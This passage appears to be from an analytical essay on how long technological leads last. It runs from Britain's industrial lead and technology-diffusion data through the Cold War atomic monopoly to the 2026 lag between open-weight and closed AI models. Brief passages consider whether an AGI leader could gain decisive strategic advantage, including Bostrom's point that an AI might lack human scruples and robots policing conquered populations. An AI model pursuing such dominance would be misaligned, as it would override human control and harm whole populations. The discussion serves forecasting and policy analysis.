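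| India | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 21 | 44 | 100 | 58 |

Britain's lead over every Western rival in the table peaked around 1860. The lead kept growing for nearly two decades after Parliament dropped the last export ban, so the bans can't have been the reason Britain stayed ahead. They may have delayed the start of catch-up, but the timing doesn't show that they did.

Once catch-up began, it was steady and rather slow. After 1860 the gap with Germany, measured on a logarithmic scale, halved about every 23 years. In Sytsma's notation that is a λ of about −0.03, much weaker convergence than the −0.15 in his "stable gap" scenario. He cites Britain's lead as one that eroded because the underlying forces favoured convergence, whatever the government did. The comparison with his scenario is loose, because the British figure is the net effect of everything that helped or hurt either country. Still, it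 suggests that a leader can stay well ahead for half a century even while its lead is shrinking.

Belgium was the first country to industrialize after Britain. Tilly (2010) traces how industry spread from Britain across north-western Europe and reached the east of the continent much later. He links this pattern to trade and to institutions that had become more favorable to markets during the eighteenth century, when many villagers already made goods at home for sale.

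Britain was still the second-richest country in the world per person in 1870, after Australia, according to the IEA (2016), a free-market think tank in London. But the United States already matched Britain in total output. By 1913 it produced 2.3 times as much as Britain, and Germany had also moved slightly ahead. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the two countries' overtaking of Britain mainly to workers leaving farms and to improvements in services. Relative productivity in manufacturing changed much less.

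The newer technologies also suited Britain less well. American total factor productivity growth rose from 0.4 percent a year in 1855–1890 to 1.3 percent in 1890–1905 and 1.5 percent in 1905–1927, while British growth was about 0.4 percent a year from 1899 to 1913. Crafts thinks the conditions that gave Britain its lead were never going to preserve it. Its early inventors needed little science, but electricity and chemicals required a good deal, and British governments had long refused to pay for primary schools. A country that leads in one general-purpose technology may not lead in the next. An AI that could invent its own successors might break this pattern, because the leader's existing technology would then produce the next one.

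### The Great Divergence

The last two rows of the table show the opposite trend. In 1750, China and India manufactured nearly as much per person as Britain. By 1913, Britain manufactured about 40 times as much per person as China and 60 times as much as India, and both Asian countries manufactured less per person than they had in 1750. China's share of world manufacturing fell from 32.8 percent in 1750 to 6.2 percent in 1900, and South Asia's fell from 24.5 to 1.7 percent. Cheaper shipping had allowed European factories to supply Asian customers.

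Historians call this separation of incomes between the West and Asia the Great Divergence, and they disagree about when it started. Because regions within Europe and within Asia differed so much, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz compared the most advanced part of each, Britain and the lower Yangzi region of China, as Merchants and Mechanics' *The Great Divergence* (2018) explains. He concluded that living standards in both were similar until about 1800. He thought Britain then became richer than the lower Yangzi because it had coal close to its industries and could import food and cotton from the Americas.

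Later work has challenged both parts of this account. Crafts reports that incomes in north-western Europe were well ahead of Asia's before the late eighteenth century, after several hundred years of growth at about 0.2 percent a year. Hanson's blog post *Britain Was Too Small* quotes a study from the *American Economic Review* that modelled British trade without the Americas and found only a modest difference. Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia could have supplied most of the same goods.

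It is still an open question why technical progress then sped up, and why it did so in Britain. Allen argues that expensive labour and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines there. Another economic historian, Joel Mokyr, gives more weight to the Enlightenment, which encouraged experiment and spread useful knowledge to skilled craftsmen. Crafts finds both explanations attractive and neither proven. Wages alone may not explain the timing, since the jenny would already have been profitable at English wages in 1650, more than a century before anyone invented it. Crafts also thinks luck may have played a part, because a few crucial inventions might have come at another time or in another country. If he is right, we can infer little about what a country can do later from the fact that it was first.

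The early industrialisers as a group gained a far larger share of the world economy than Britain did alone. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 26 percent of world output in 1820, 44 percent in 1870 and 55 percent in 1913. Over those 93 years, their output grew on average about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a slightly larger lead than Britain had on its own in its best 50 years. Some of the gain came from European migrants settling new land.

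### Industry and empire

By 1913 Europeans and their descendants ruled most of the world's land, but much of the conquest came too early to be explained by steam and steel. Spain took Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century. The East India Company, a London trading firm with its own army, won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and by 1820 it governed most of India directly or through dependent princes. By then, steam had added less than 1 percent to British productivity.

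Older advantages fit these dates better. European states had spent centuries fighting one another with warships and drilled infantry, and Britain had what Crafts calls a strong but constrained state, with a tax base sound enough to pay for such forces. Britain's opponents were often weak for reasons of their own. Maddison dates the decline in Indian incomes from 1700 and attributes it to the collapse of the Mughal Empire and the cost of adjusting to British rule.

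Industry mattered more in the nineteenth century. Britain used iron steamships against China in the war of 1839 to 1842, and steamers, railways and machine guns helped Europeans divide up Africa after 1880.

Military power may have helped British industry as much as industry helped the military. In the same trade model, Britain's income per person rises by 45 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s. If a victorious France had cut Britain off from foreign markets and raw materials, the rise would have been only 5 percent. Britain's lead depended on access to the rest of the world, which the navy protected. Davidson imagines a bloc growing rich behind closed borders, which Britain apparently could not have done.

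Conquest also affected who could catch up. Japan's old regime, which had kept most foreigners out since 1639, fell in 1868 under pressure from Russia, Britain and the United States. The new government took over the income that had supported an idle warrior class and spent it on development and a modern army. From 1870 to 1913 Japan's economy grew by 2.4 percent a year, faster than Britain's. India grew by 1.0 percent under British rule, and China, which foreign powers had forced to open its ports, by 0.6 percent. This comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers only three countries, which also differed in many other ways. But the latecomers that caught up with Britain all had governments of their own, which could protect their industries and hire foreign engineers. A leader that used a temporary lead to take over other countries might therefore keep its lead by preventing them from catching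 up.

### A group of rivals

No manufacturing firm came close to dominating the world. The East India Company came closest of any firm, and its power came from soldiers and taxes. In 1820 India produced 16 percent of world output, three times as much as Britain. But the company governed this economy without owning its output, and Parliament gradually took away the company's power. It began to supervise the company in 1773, later ended its trading monopoly, and took over its Indian territories in 1858.

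Britain led the world in industry for most of the nineteenth century, but it produced less than a tenth of world output at every date in Maddison's estimates. Even in 1870, France and Germany together produced more than Britain. The gap between Britain and the rest of the world was widest for about 50 years, and the United States passed Britain in total output soon afterwards.

A group of competing states dominated, much as Hanson thought. If growth was steady between Maddison's dates, Western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled passed half of world output in the early 1890s and stayed above it for about eight decades. Their share was 51 percent in 1973 and 46 percent in 1998. For much of those eight decades, they also ruled a large part of the rest of the world. But they never acted as one bloc. They copied one another's machines, competed for colonies and fought two world wars,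 which left the European powers too weak to hold their empires for long.

Britain's small population also limited its share of world output. With about 2.5 percent of the world's people in 1870, Britain would have needed an income per person 39 times that of the rest of the world to produce half of world output, but its income per person was about four times as high. An economy with AGI could make its own workers, so Britain's small population is weaker evidence about AI than how quickly neighbouring countries learned to copy Britain.

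## How fast later technologies spread, and how long leads lasted

Britain's neighbours took about half a century to catch up with its factories, and its export bans made little visible difference. Later technologies have reached other countries sooner, but many countries still use them far less than the leaders do. Rivals have usually matched strategic weapons within a few years.

### How long countries waited

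In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 major technologies of the past two centuries, in fields such as transport, steel, electricity and computing. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records rarely show when a country got its first telephone or tractor, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. Use of a new technology grows very fast at first and then more slowly, because each new version adds less to those a country already has. If two countries are otherwise alike and growth is slowing more sharply in one, that country must have started more recently. The method needs records from the early years, because the slowdown eventually becomes too slight to measure. In the 2008 draft of their paper, they obtained precise and plausible dates for two-thirds of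 the 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies that had enough data.

The lags in the draft also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explain three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Countries can also shorten their lags, as Japan did during its rise in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and the "East Asian Tigers" did after 1950.

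Such changes of rank are unusual, though. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the countries that use one technology most tend to use the others most too. For a typical technology, the gaps in use between countries shrink by about 4 percent a year, which halves them in about 17 years. Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario assumes that followers catch up nearly four times as fast. But gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones, so his assumption may suit recent technologies better.

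### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated the adoption lag, which is how long a country waits for a technology to arrive, from the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology the country then has, after allowing for its income. Earlier work had often combined the two. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet.

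Their fitted trends give the following typical values. "The West" means 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in the West | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity of use elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

The delay before a technology reaches a country can shrink while differences in use between countries grow. For example, the internet arrives in a country when a few people in the capital connect, but its use remains low if most firms and homes don't. The 24 percent figure is rough, because the date of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity of use outside the West.

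A lag and a low intensity of use affect incomes differently. A country that is always D years behind an economy growing at rate g is poorer by this factor:

income ratio = e^(g × D)

Before the Industrial Revolution, when Western Europe grew by about 0.2 percent a year, a 42-year lag made the leaders only 9 percent richer than the followers. At 2 percent a year, the same lag makes them 2.3 times as rich. A country's income can therefore fall far behind even if the country adopts new technology as quickly as before. Comin and Mestieri simulated this by raising the growth of the world's best technology after 1765 while keeping lags and intensity at their old values. In their simulation, the income gap between the West and the rest had slightly more than doubled by 2000.

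Using technologies less intensively lowers a country's income, however fast the leaders grow. In the same model, if a country uses every technology at 55 percent of the Western intensity, the West is 2.4 times as rich as that country in the long run. At 24 percent, the West is 7.5 times as rich.

With the actual trends in both lags and intensity of use, the simulated income gap grows 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the real increase. Lags account for half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags helped poorer countries, but the growing difference in intensity of use outweighed this benefit. If intensity had stayed at its early level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

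Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged. They account for richer countries buying more technology, but bad roads or weak governments could hold back both income and use. Their results therefore don't show that supplying more machines would close the gap.

In the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks, solar power and electric cars. They found an average lag of 41 years. Developing countries used the technologies at about 53 percent of the intensity in advanced economies, but the gap seemed to disappear for recent mobile networks, with 4G at 135 percent. But the data for those networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. This is closer to measuring arrival than use, so it is weak evidence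 that poorer countries are catching up in use.

### Technologies missing from the data

Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a collection of 104. They needed good records for rich and poor countries, including the early years of adoption, so the sample favours technologies that spread widely and would omit any that their inventors kept secret. Comin and Mestieri then discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

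Recent lags also look short partly because countries that have not yet adopted a technology are left out of the average. 4G appeared in 2009, so no country could yet have a lag of 40 years. The dates of invention are debatable too. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype, but people were driving electric cars in 1900. Using the earlier date would make the lag much longer.

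The largest problem is that a leader's strongest rivals are usually among the fastest adopters, so averages over more than 100 countries are a poor guide to its lead over them. The fastest tenth of the countries in Comin and Mestieri's sample had the internet within about three years. A leader might stay decades ahead of most countries but only months ahead of the one country able to constrain it.

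### From invention to productivity

A new technology can take decades to raise productivity, even in the country that invents it. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured how much stationary steam engines and railways together added to annual growth in British output per worker.

| Period | Added by steam, percentage points a year | Horsepower of stationary engines at the end |
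|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 35,000 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 160,000 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | about 490,000 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 | about 1.7 million |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | about 9.7 million |

Steam power's best decades began about 80 years after Watt's 1769 patent. High-pressure engines eventually needed 60 percent less coal than Watt's for the same power, but they required strong boilers that textile mills could not buy cheaply until the 1840s. Between 1830 and 1870, the yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell from about £20 to £8. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

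Electricity took about half as long. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light (David 1990). Steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the power for driving machinery at that time (Devine 1983). Electric motors provided 78 percent of that power in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay. Electricity was expensive until the First World War, and factory owners had little reason to scrap equipment that still worked. Many of those who switched used each electric motor to turn a long shaft that drove a group of machines, much as a steam engine had. The larger gains came in the 1920s, when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production,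 use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity was one cause, but the end of mass immigration had raised wages, which gave firms another reason to reorganise.

A follower can copy a technology and still fall further behind, as Britain seems to have done with factory electrification. British factories started later but had about as much electric power as American ones by the end of the 1930s. Yet productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, and the American lead in output per worker widened during the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience coping with high wages, and that American schools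 produced more people who could learn new routines quickly.

These delays help followers by giving them decades to copy an invention before it makes its inventor much richer. But the delays are getting shorter. By Crafts's figures, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, almost twice as much as steam ever added in Britain. The contribution rose to 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. If AI systems could redesign factories and run them without waiting for people to learn how, the next delay might be much shorter.

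### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy can use, rather than by inventing them first. He argues against the "leading sectors" theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* illustrates that theory with the political scientist Daniel Drezner's remark that great powers have historically become dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarises Ding's view as the claim that long-run growth depends on how many sectors adopt a technology.

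Ding's best evidence comes from the rise of the United States. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the country the world's largest economy. He also cites Japan, which led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. He thinks the most important factor is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to many uses.

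By 1913 the United States produced more than twice as much as Britain, but it also had more than twice as many people. By Maddison's estimates, its income per person was only about 8 percent higher, so better diffusion can explain little of the difference in total output by that date. Diffusion may explain more of what happened in the 1920s.

It is also hard to tell whether adopting technologies widely makes countries grow. Rich countries with good schools and large markets adopt technologies widely, but the same advantages would make them grow anyway. Ding has only a few industrial revolutions to compare, and historians decide which technologies were general-purpose after seeing which ones spread.

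His theory suggests that inventing the best AI might not be enough to dominate, since a rival that used slightly worse AI throughout its economy could do better. This assumes that the rival can get good AI, which the leader might refuse to sell.

### Races for strategic weapons

Governments have strong reasons to copy a weapon quickly, whatever it costs. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the years in which countries acquired strategically important technologies to estimate how far ahead a leading AI project might be. The dates of the first successful tests or launches give these intervals for four of them:

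| Technology | First country | Second country | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Long-range missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

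The first Soviet hydrogen bomb can be dated to 1953 or 1955. The device tested in 1953 got only a small part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until 1955. But the American device of 1952 weighed more than 60 tonnes, so it was not a usable weapon. Which country came first can also depend on the milestone. The Soviet Union flew a long-range missile first, but Bostrom's list puts the United States a year ahead in deploying them.

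Bostrom concludes that a leading project would probably be a few months to a few years ahead of its closest rival. Whether it could dominate would depend on how long the rise to superintelligence takes. The leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began if the rise took days or weeks, but several projects would probably go through it at the same time if it took many years.

The list covers races in which both sides spent enormous sums. Leads can last far longer than one or two years when rivals don't try as hard. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and nobody else had done so 50 years later. American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, more than 30 years before China's first stealth fighter. Neither lead brought world domination. The shorter leads on the list are a better guide to AI if rival governments recognise its importance early and spend enough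 to keep up.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It was also unusually rich. By Maddison's estimates, it produced 27 percent of world output in 1950, almost three times the Soviet share. In 1945, with much of Europe and Asia in ruins, its share was probably about a third.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was not enough to control the Soviet Union. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and few of its aircraft could carry them. It had also sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops occupied eastern Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but would neither make the country surrender nor stop its army from advancing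 into western Europe.

The monopoly didn't give the United States much bargaining power either. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and the United States and Britain supplied the city by air instead of threatening to bomb Moscow.

American leaders also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, their intelligence officials thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one that August, partly because spies had given them the American design. A country that expects its lead to last four more years has less reason to hurry or take terrible risks.

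The United States helped other countries recover after World War II rather than trying to stop them. It gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan because it wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. Western Europe and Japan then grew faster than the United States, whose share of world output fell to 22 percent by 1973.

So the United States had a monopoly on one weapon without a decisive strategic advantage. It might have gained one if it had made bombs much faster, or if the Soviet Union had taken ten more years to build its own. Even then, it might not have used that advantage, since many Americans thought an unprovoked nuclear attack monstrous. Bostrom warns that an AI might not have such scruples, or the caution and internal disagreements that often restrain governments. An AI lead could also differ because AI could help build the factories and weapons needed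 to exploit the lead, which atomic bombs could not do.

### Would a 30-year lead be enough?

Kokotajlo bases his guess that a 30-year lead would have been decisive on imagined wars between one country and the world of a generation earlier. He expresses the odds in chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means about a 90 percent chance of winning. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had such an advantage over the entire world of 1910.

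Kokotajlo gives several reasons. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one new ship could have beaten a fleet of old ones. In the twentieth century, fighter aircraft could have kept shooting down aircraft from 30 years earlier until running out of ammunition. Small, advanced countries also conquered huge empires. He thinks that in 1910 any great power could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

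Rapid progress can hurt a leader too. *National Power After AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that major innovations change the value of what countries already have. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made its own many older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. Germany could then compete to build the new type from a much more equal start.

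The main objection to Kokotajlo's example is that a modern army depends on the trade and industry of its own time. Germany in 1939 imported most of its oil and much of its iron ore. The world of 1910 produced far less oil, and its factories could not have made parts for German tanks and aircraft. Napoleon's soldiers could take food and usable weapons from the countries they crossed, but a tank division could not get fuel from the farms it passed. Without enough fuel and parts, the invasion might have stopped after reaching Paris.

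Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized western Europe and its industry before German supplies ran out, or adapted its economy within a year or two. When his critic pointed to Germany's small reserves of fuel and ammunition, Kokotajlo accepted that he might be wrong.

The objection arises partly from imagining a country sent back in time. A country that built a 30-year lead in its own era would have had years to arrange its supplies. It would still be vulnerable if it depended on other countries for something essential, as the leading AI countries depend on the Netherlands for chip-printing machines.

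Real wars support part of Kokotajlo's claim. In 1991, an American-led coalition took six weeks to defeat an Iraqi army equipped largely with weapons designed from the 1950s to the 1970s, and lost only a few hundred soldiers. But the coalition had first spent more than five months moving troops and supplies to friendly ports in Saudi Arabia, and a country at war with the whole world would have no friendly ports. In Afghanistan, the Taliban fought largely with weapons left over from a war that ended in 1989. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

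A lead of a few decades therefore seems enough to destroy an opposing army when supplies are secure. Governing the defeated population is harder, because it requires many loyal people for a long time. Robots that could do police work and guard duty, which no past leader had, would remove much of that difficulty.

### Late adopters after AGI

A leader might also pull ahead peacefully if AGI reached other countries late. Suppose AGI raises growth in the leading economy from 2 to 18 percent a year, and everyone else follows the same path D years later. By the time all of them are growing at 18 percent, the leader's output relative to the others' has risen by a factor of e^(0.16 × D). This is Comin and Mestieri's effect of a lag at a much higher growth rate, and the factor is the same whether growth rises suddenly or gradually. For a country that starts with a quarter of world output, it gives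 these results:

| Lag of all other countries | Rise in the leader's output relative to theirs | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 28% |
| 3 years | 1.6-fold | 35% |
| 10 years | 5-fold | 62% |
| 20 years | 25-fold | 89% |

One large rival that keeps pace can hold the leader below half of world output. If the United States starts with 25 percent of world output and China with 17, and only the remaining countries lag by ten years, the United States ends up with about 47 percent and China with 32. Most of the world would be much poorer relative to both.

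How long a country waits will depend partly on its wages. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money where it replaces a worker who earns $60,000, but not where the worker earns $6,000. If robots cost the same everywhere, an employer in the poorer country waits until the price has fallen another tenfold:

lag = time for the cost of machines to halve × log₂(wage ratio)

If wages differ tenfold and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. If costs halve every six months, it is 20 months. Faster progress in making robots would shorten the lag, but each year of lag would leave the follower further behind if the leaders also grew faster. Poorer countries would probably wait longer than the formula implies, because they pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity.

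AI could help late adopters in other ways. A chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough engineers might get much of that expertise from an AI model. Governments in rich countries might also restrict automation to protect jobs, which would give other countries time to catch up.

If growth in the leading economies eventually slowed, countries on the same path would close most of the gap. But many countries have never used earlier technologies as intensively as the leaders, and a follower that automated only half as much of its economy could stay behind permanently. Poorer countries might also lose one of the usual ways to catch up. Japan and the East Asian Tigers began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and used the earnings to buy better machines. If robots in rich countries could make the same goods for less, poorer countries would have to find something else to sell, such as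 minerals or energy.

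## What the AI industry shows so far

Most earlier technologies took decades to reach poorer countries. AI has spread faster so far, partly because several companies, most of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can download and run these "open-weight" models. The leading American companies keep their best models "closed", selling access to them but keeping the weights secret. China's strongest model at the end of 2026 is open-weight, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is also a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States.

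### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days had passed since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

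The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so it is always shortest at release. A company that is 64 days behind at release and releases nothing better for 100 days is on average 114 days behind over that period.

Other researchers have used different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of it for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also covers hacking. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can finish, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have questions that are not public.

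| Source | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

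The last two rows suggest that the usual figures make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. Companies can tune their models for well-known tests, and published questions can end up in the training data. Neither helps with questions that the test makers have kept private.

Estimates for single models are also very uncertain. Epoch AI gave an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, a score of 151.6 in April 2026. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. But the margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that also includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. For this model, the data fit any lag from eight months to none. (Some of the error is probably common to all the models, which would make the comparison firmer than that.)

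The lag shows no clear trend either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's studies, put the general lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. One good release can change the lag by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, put it at nearly ten months when DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Raschka put it at just over four months when the company released R1 a few weeks later.

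A lag in days also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is now. When Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, raised the top score on Raschka's scale to 368, Kimi's lag did not change, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. The gap in scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, however, has grown. In September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later reported 65 points for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of the increase came from new tests in the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

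The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on an earlier version of the index, and Artificial Analysis put Meta's best model at 48. In late November, Fable 5.2 was ahead only on the setting that put no limit on how long it worked. One setting lower, it tied with its rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The order below the top two changes often. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* ranked Moonshot third in the world, ahead of Meta and Google.

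### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons measure from the date a company releases a model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, but gave access only to selected organisations that protect software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at this. Those five months don't include the time Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

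OpenAI has published figures for how well its models, including unreleased ones, predict text. This is a rough measure of what they learn in the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the next internal model is ahead of GPT-6.2.

Secret models make the published lag too short only if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. If the leader waits six months and the follower one, the true lag is five months longer than the published one. Chinese companies seem to hold their models back for less time. Moonshot, for example, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and planned to publish its weights within about ten days. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the table shows, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

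A company gains little advantage from a model it is only testing for safety, but using a model for its own research could help it find the next improvement before rivals have seen the previous one.

### DeepSeek and distillation

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of catching up. It came out four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, 2025). Epoch AI describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also made R1 easier to copy by publishing its weights and letting chatbot users read its full reasoning. After R1, a group of Chinese companies overtook Meta, which had made the most prominent open-weight models.

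Many people in the industry think that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, explains much of China's recent progress, though several leading Chinese companies deny it. American companies are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and companies now hide most of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware speculates that these defences and a shortage of chips could lengthen China's lag to nine months. Distillation probably works better for catching up with the leader than for passing it, since the follower learns from models the leader has already built.

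The American response to Kimi K3 shows how hard it would be for a government to stop diffusion. In late July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and at banning American firms from using Chinese models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia then circulated an open letter against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI, which compete with the Chinese companies, signed it a day later. Within the week 235 companies had signed, though Anthropic was not among the early signatories.

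### Chips and spending

A follower needs much less computing power to reach a given level of capability than the leader needed to get there first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored 147 six months earlier with about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 80 times as many. Epoch calls the figure for Grok speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. The gap is smaller for another American model, GPT-5, which scored 150 and by Epoch's estimate took 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5.

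This helps explain why American export controls on advanced chips haven't stopped Chinese companies from staying within months of the frontier. Those companies also got round the controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips. If the reports are right, the controls have begun to slow China's model development, but the evidence is only a few weeks old.

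China's own chips are much weaker than American ones. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, so it would take 25 of Huawei's chips to match one Rubin on this measure. The gap in memory speed, which often limits how fast a model runs, is only about fivefold.

The shortage has a larger effect on how many people can use a model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights gets around this by letting foreign companies run the model on their own chips, but few can do so easily. K3's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the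 best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below. A small country or firm can therefore download a nearly first-rate model without having enough chips to use it much.

The leaders are short of chips too. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing than it could supply. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.9 billion of its $17 billion revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, half of it before December 2030. The quarter's computing spending was 58 percent of revenue, whereas Sytsma assumed that a bloc would put at most 10 percent of extra income into hardware. A whole country could hardly spend such a large share, but Anthropic's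 spending shows how strongly the loop from income to hardware can work in one firm.

Money and models are both concentrated in a few places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. But China's share of models overstates its share of computing power, because its companies train their models with relatively few chips.

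### Who uses AI

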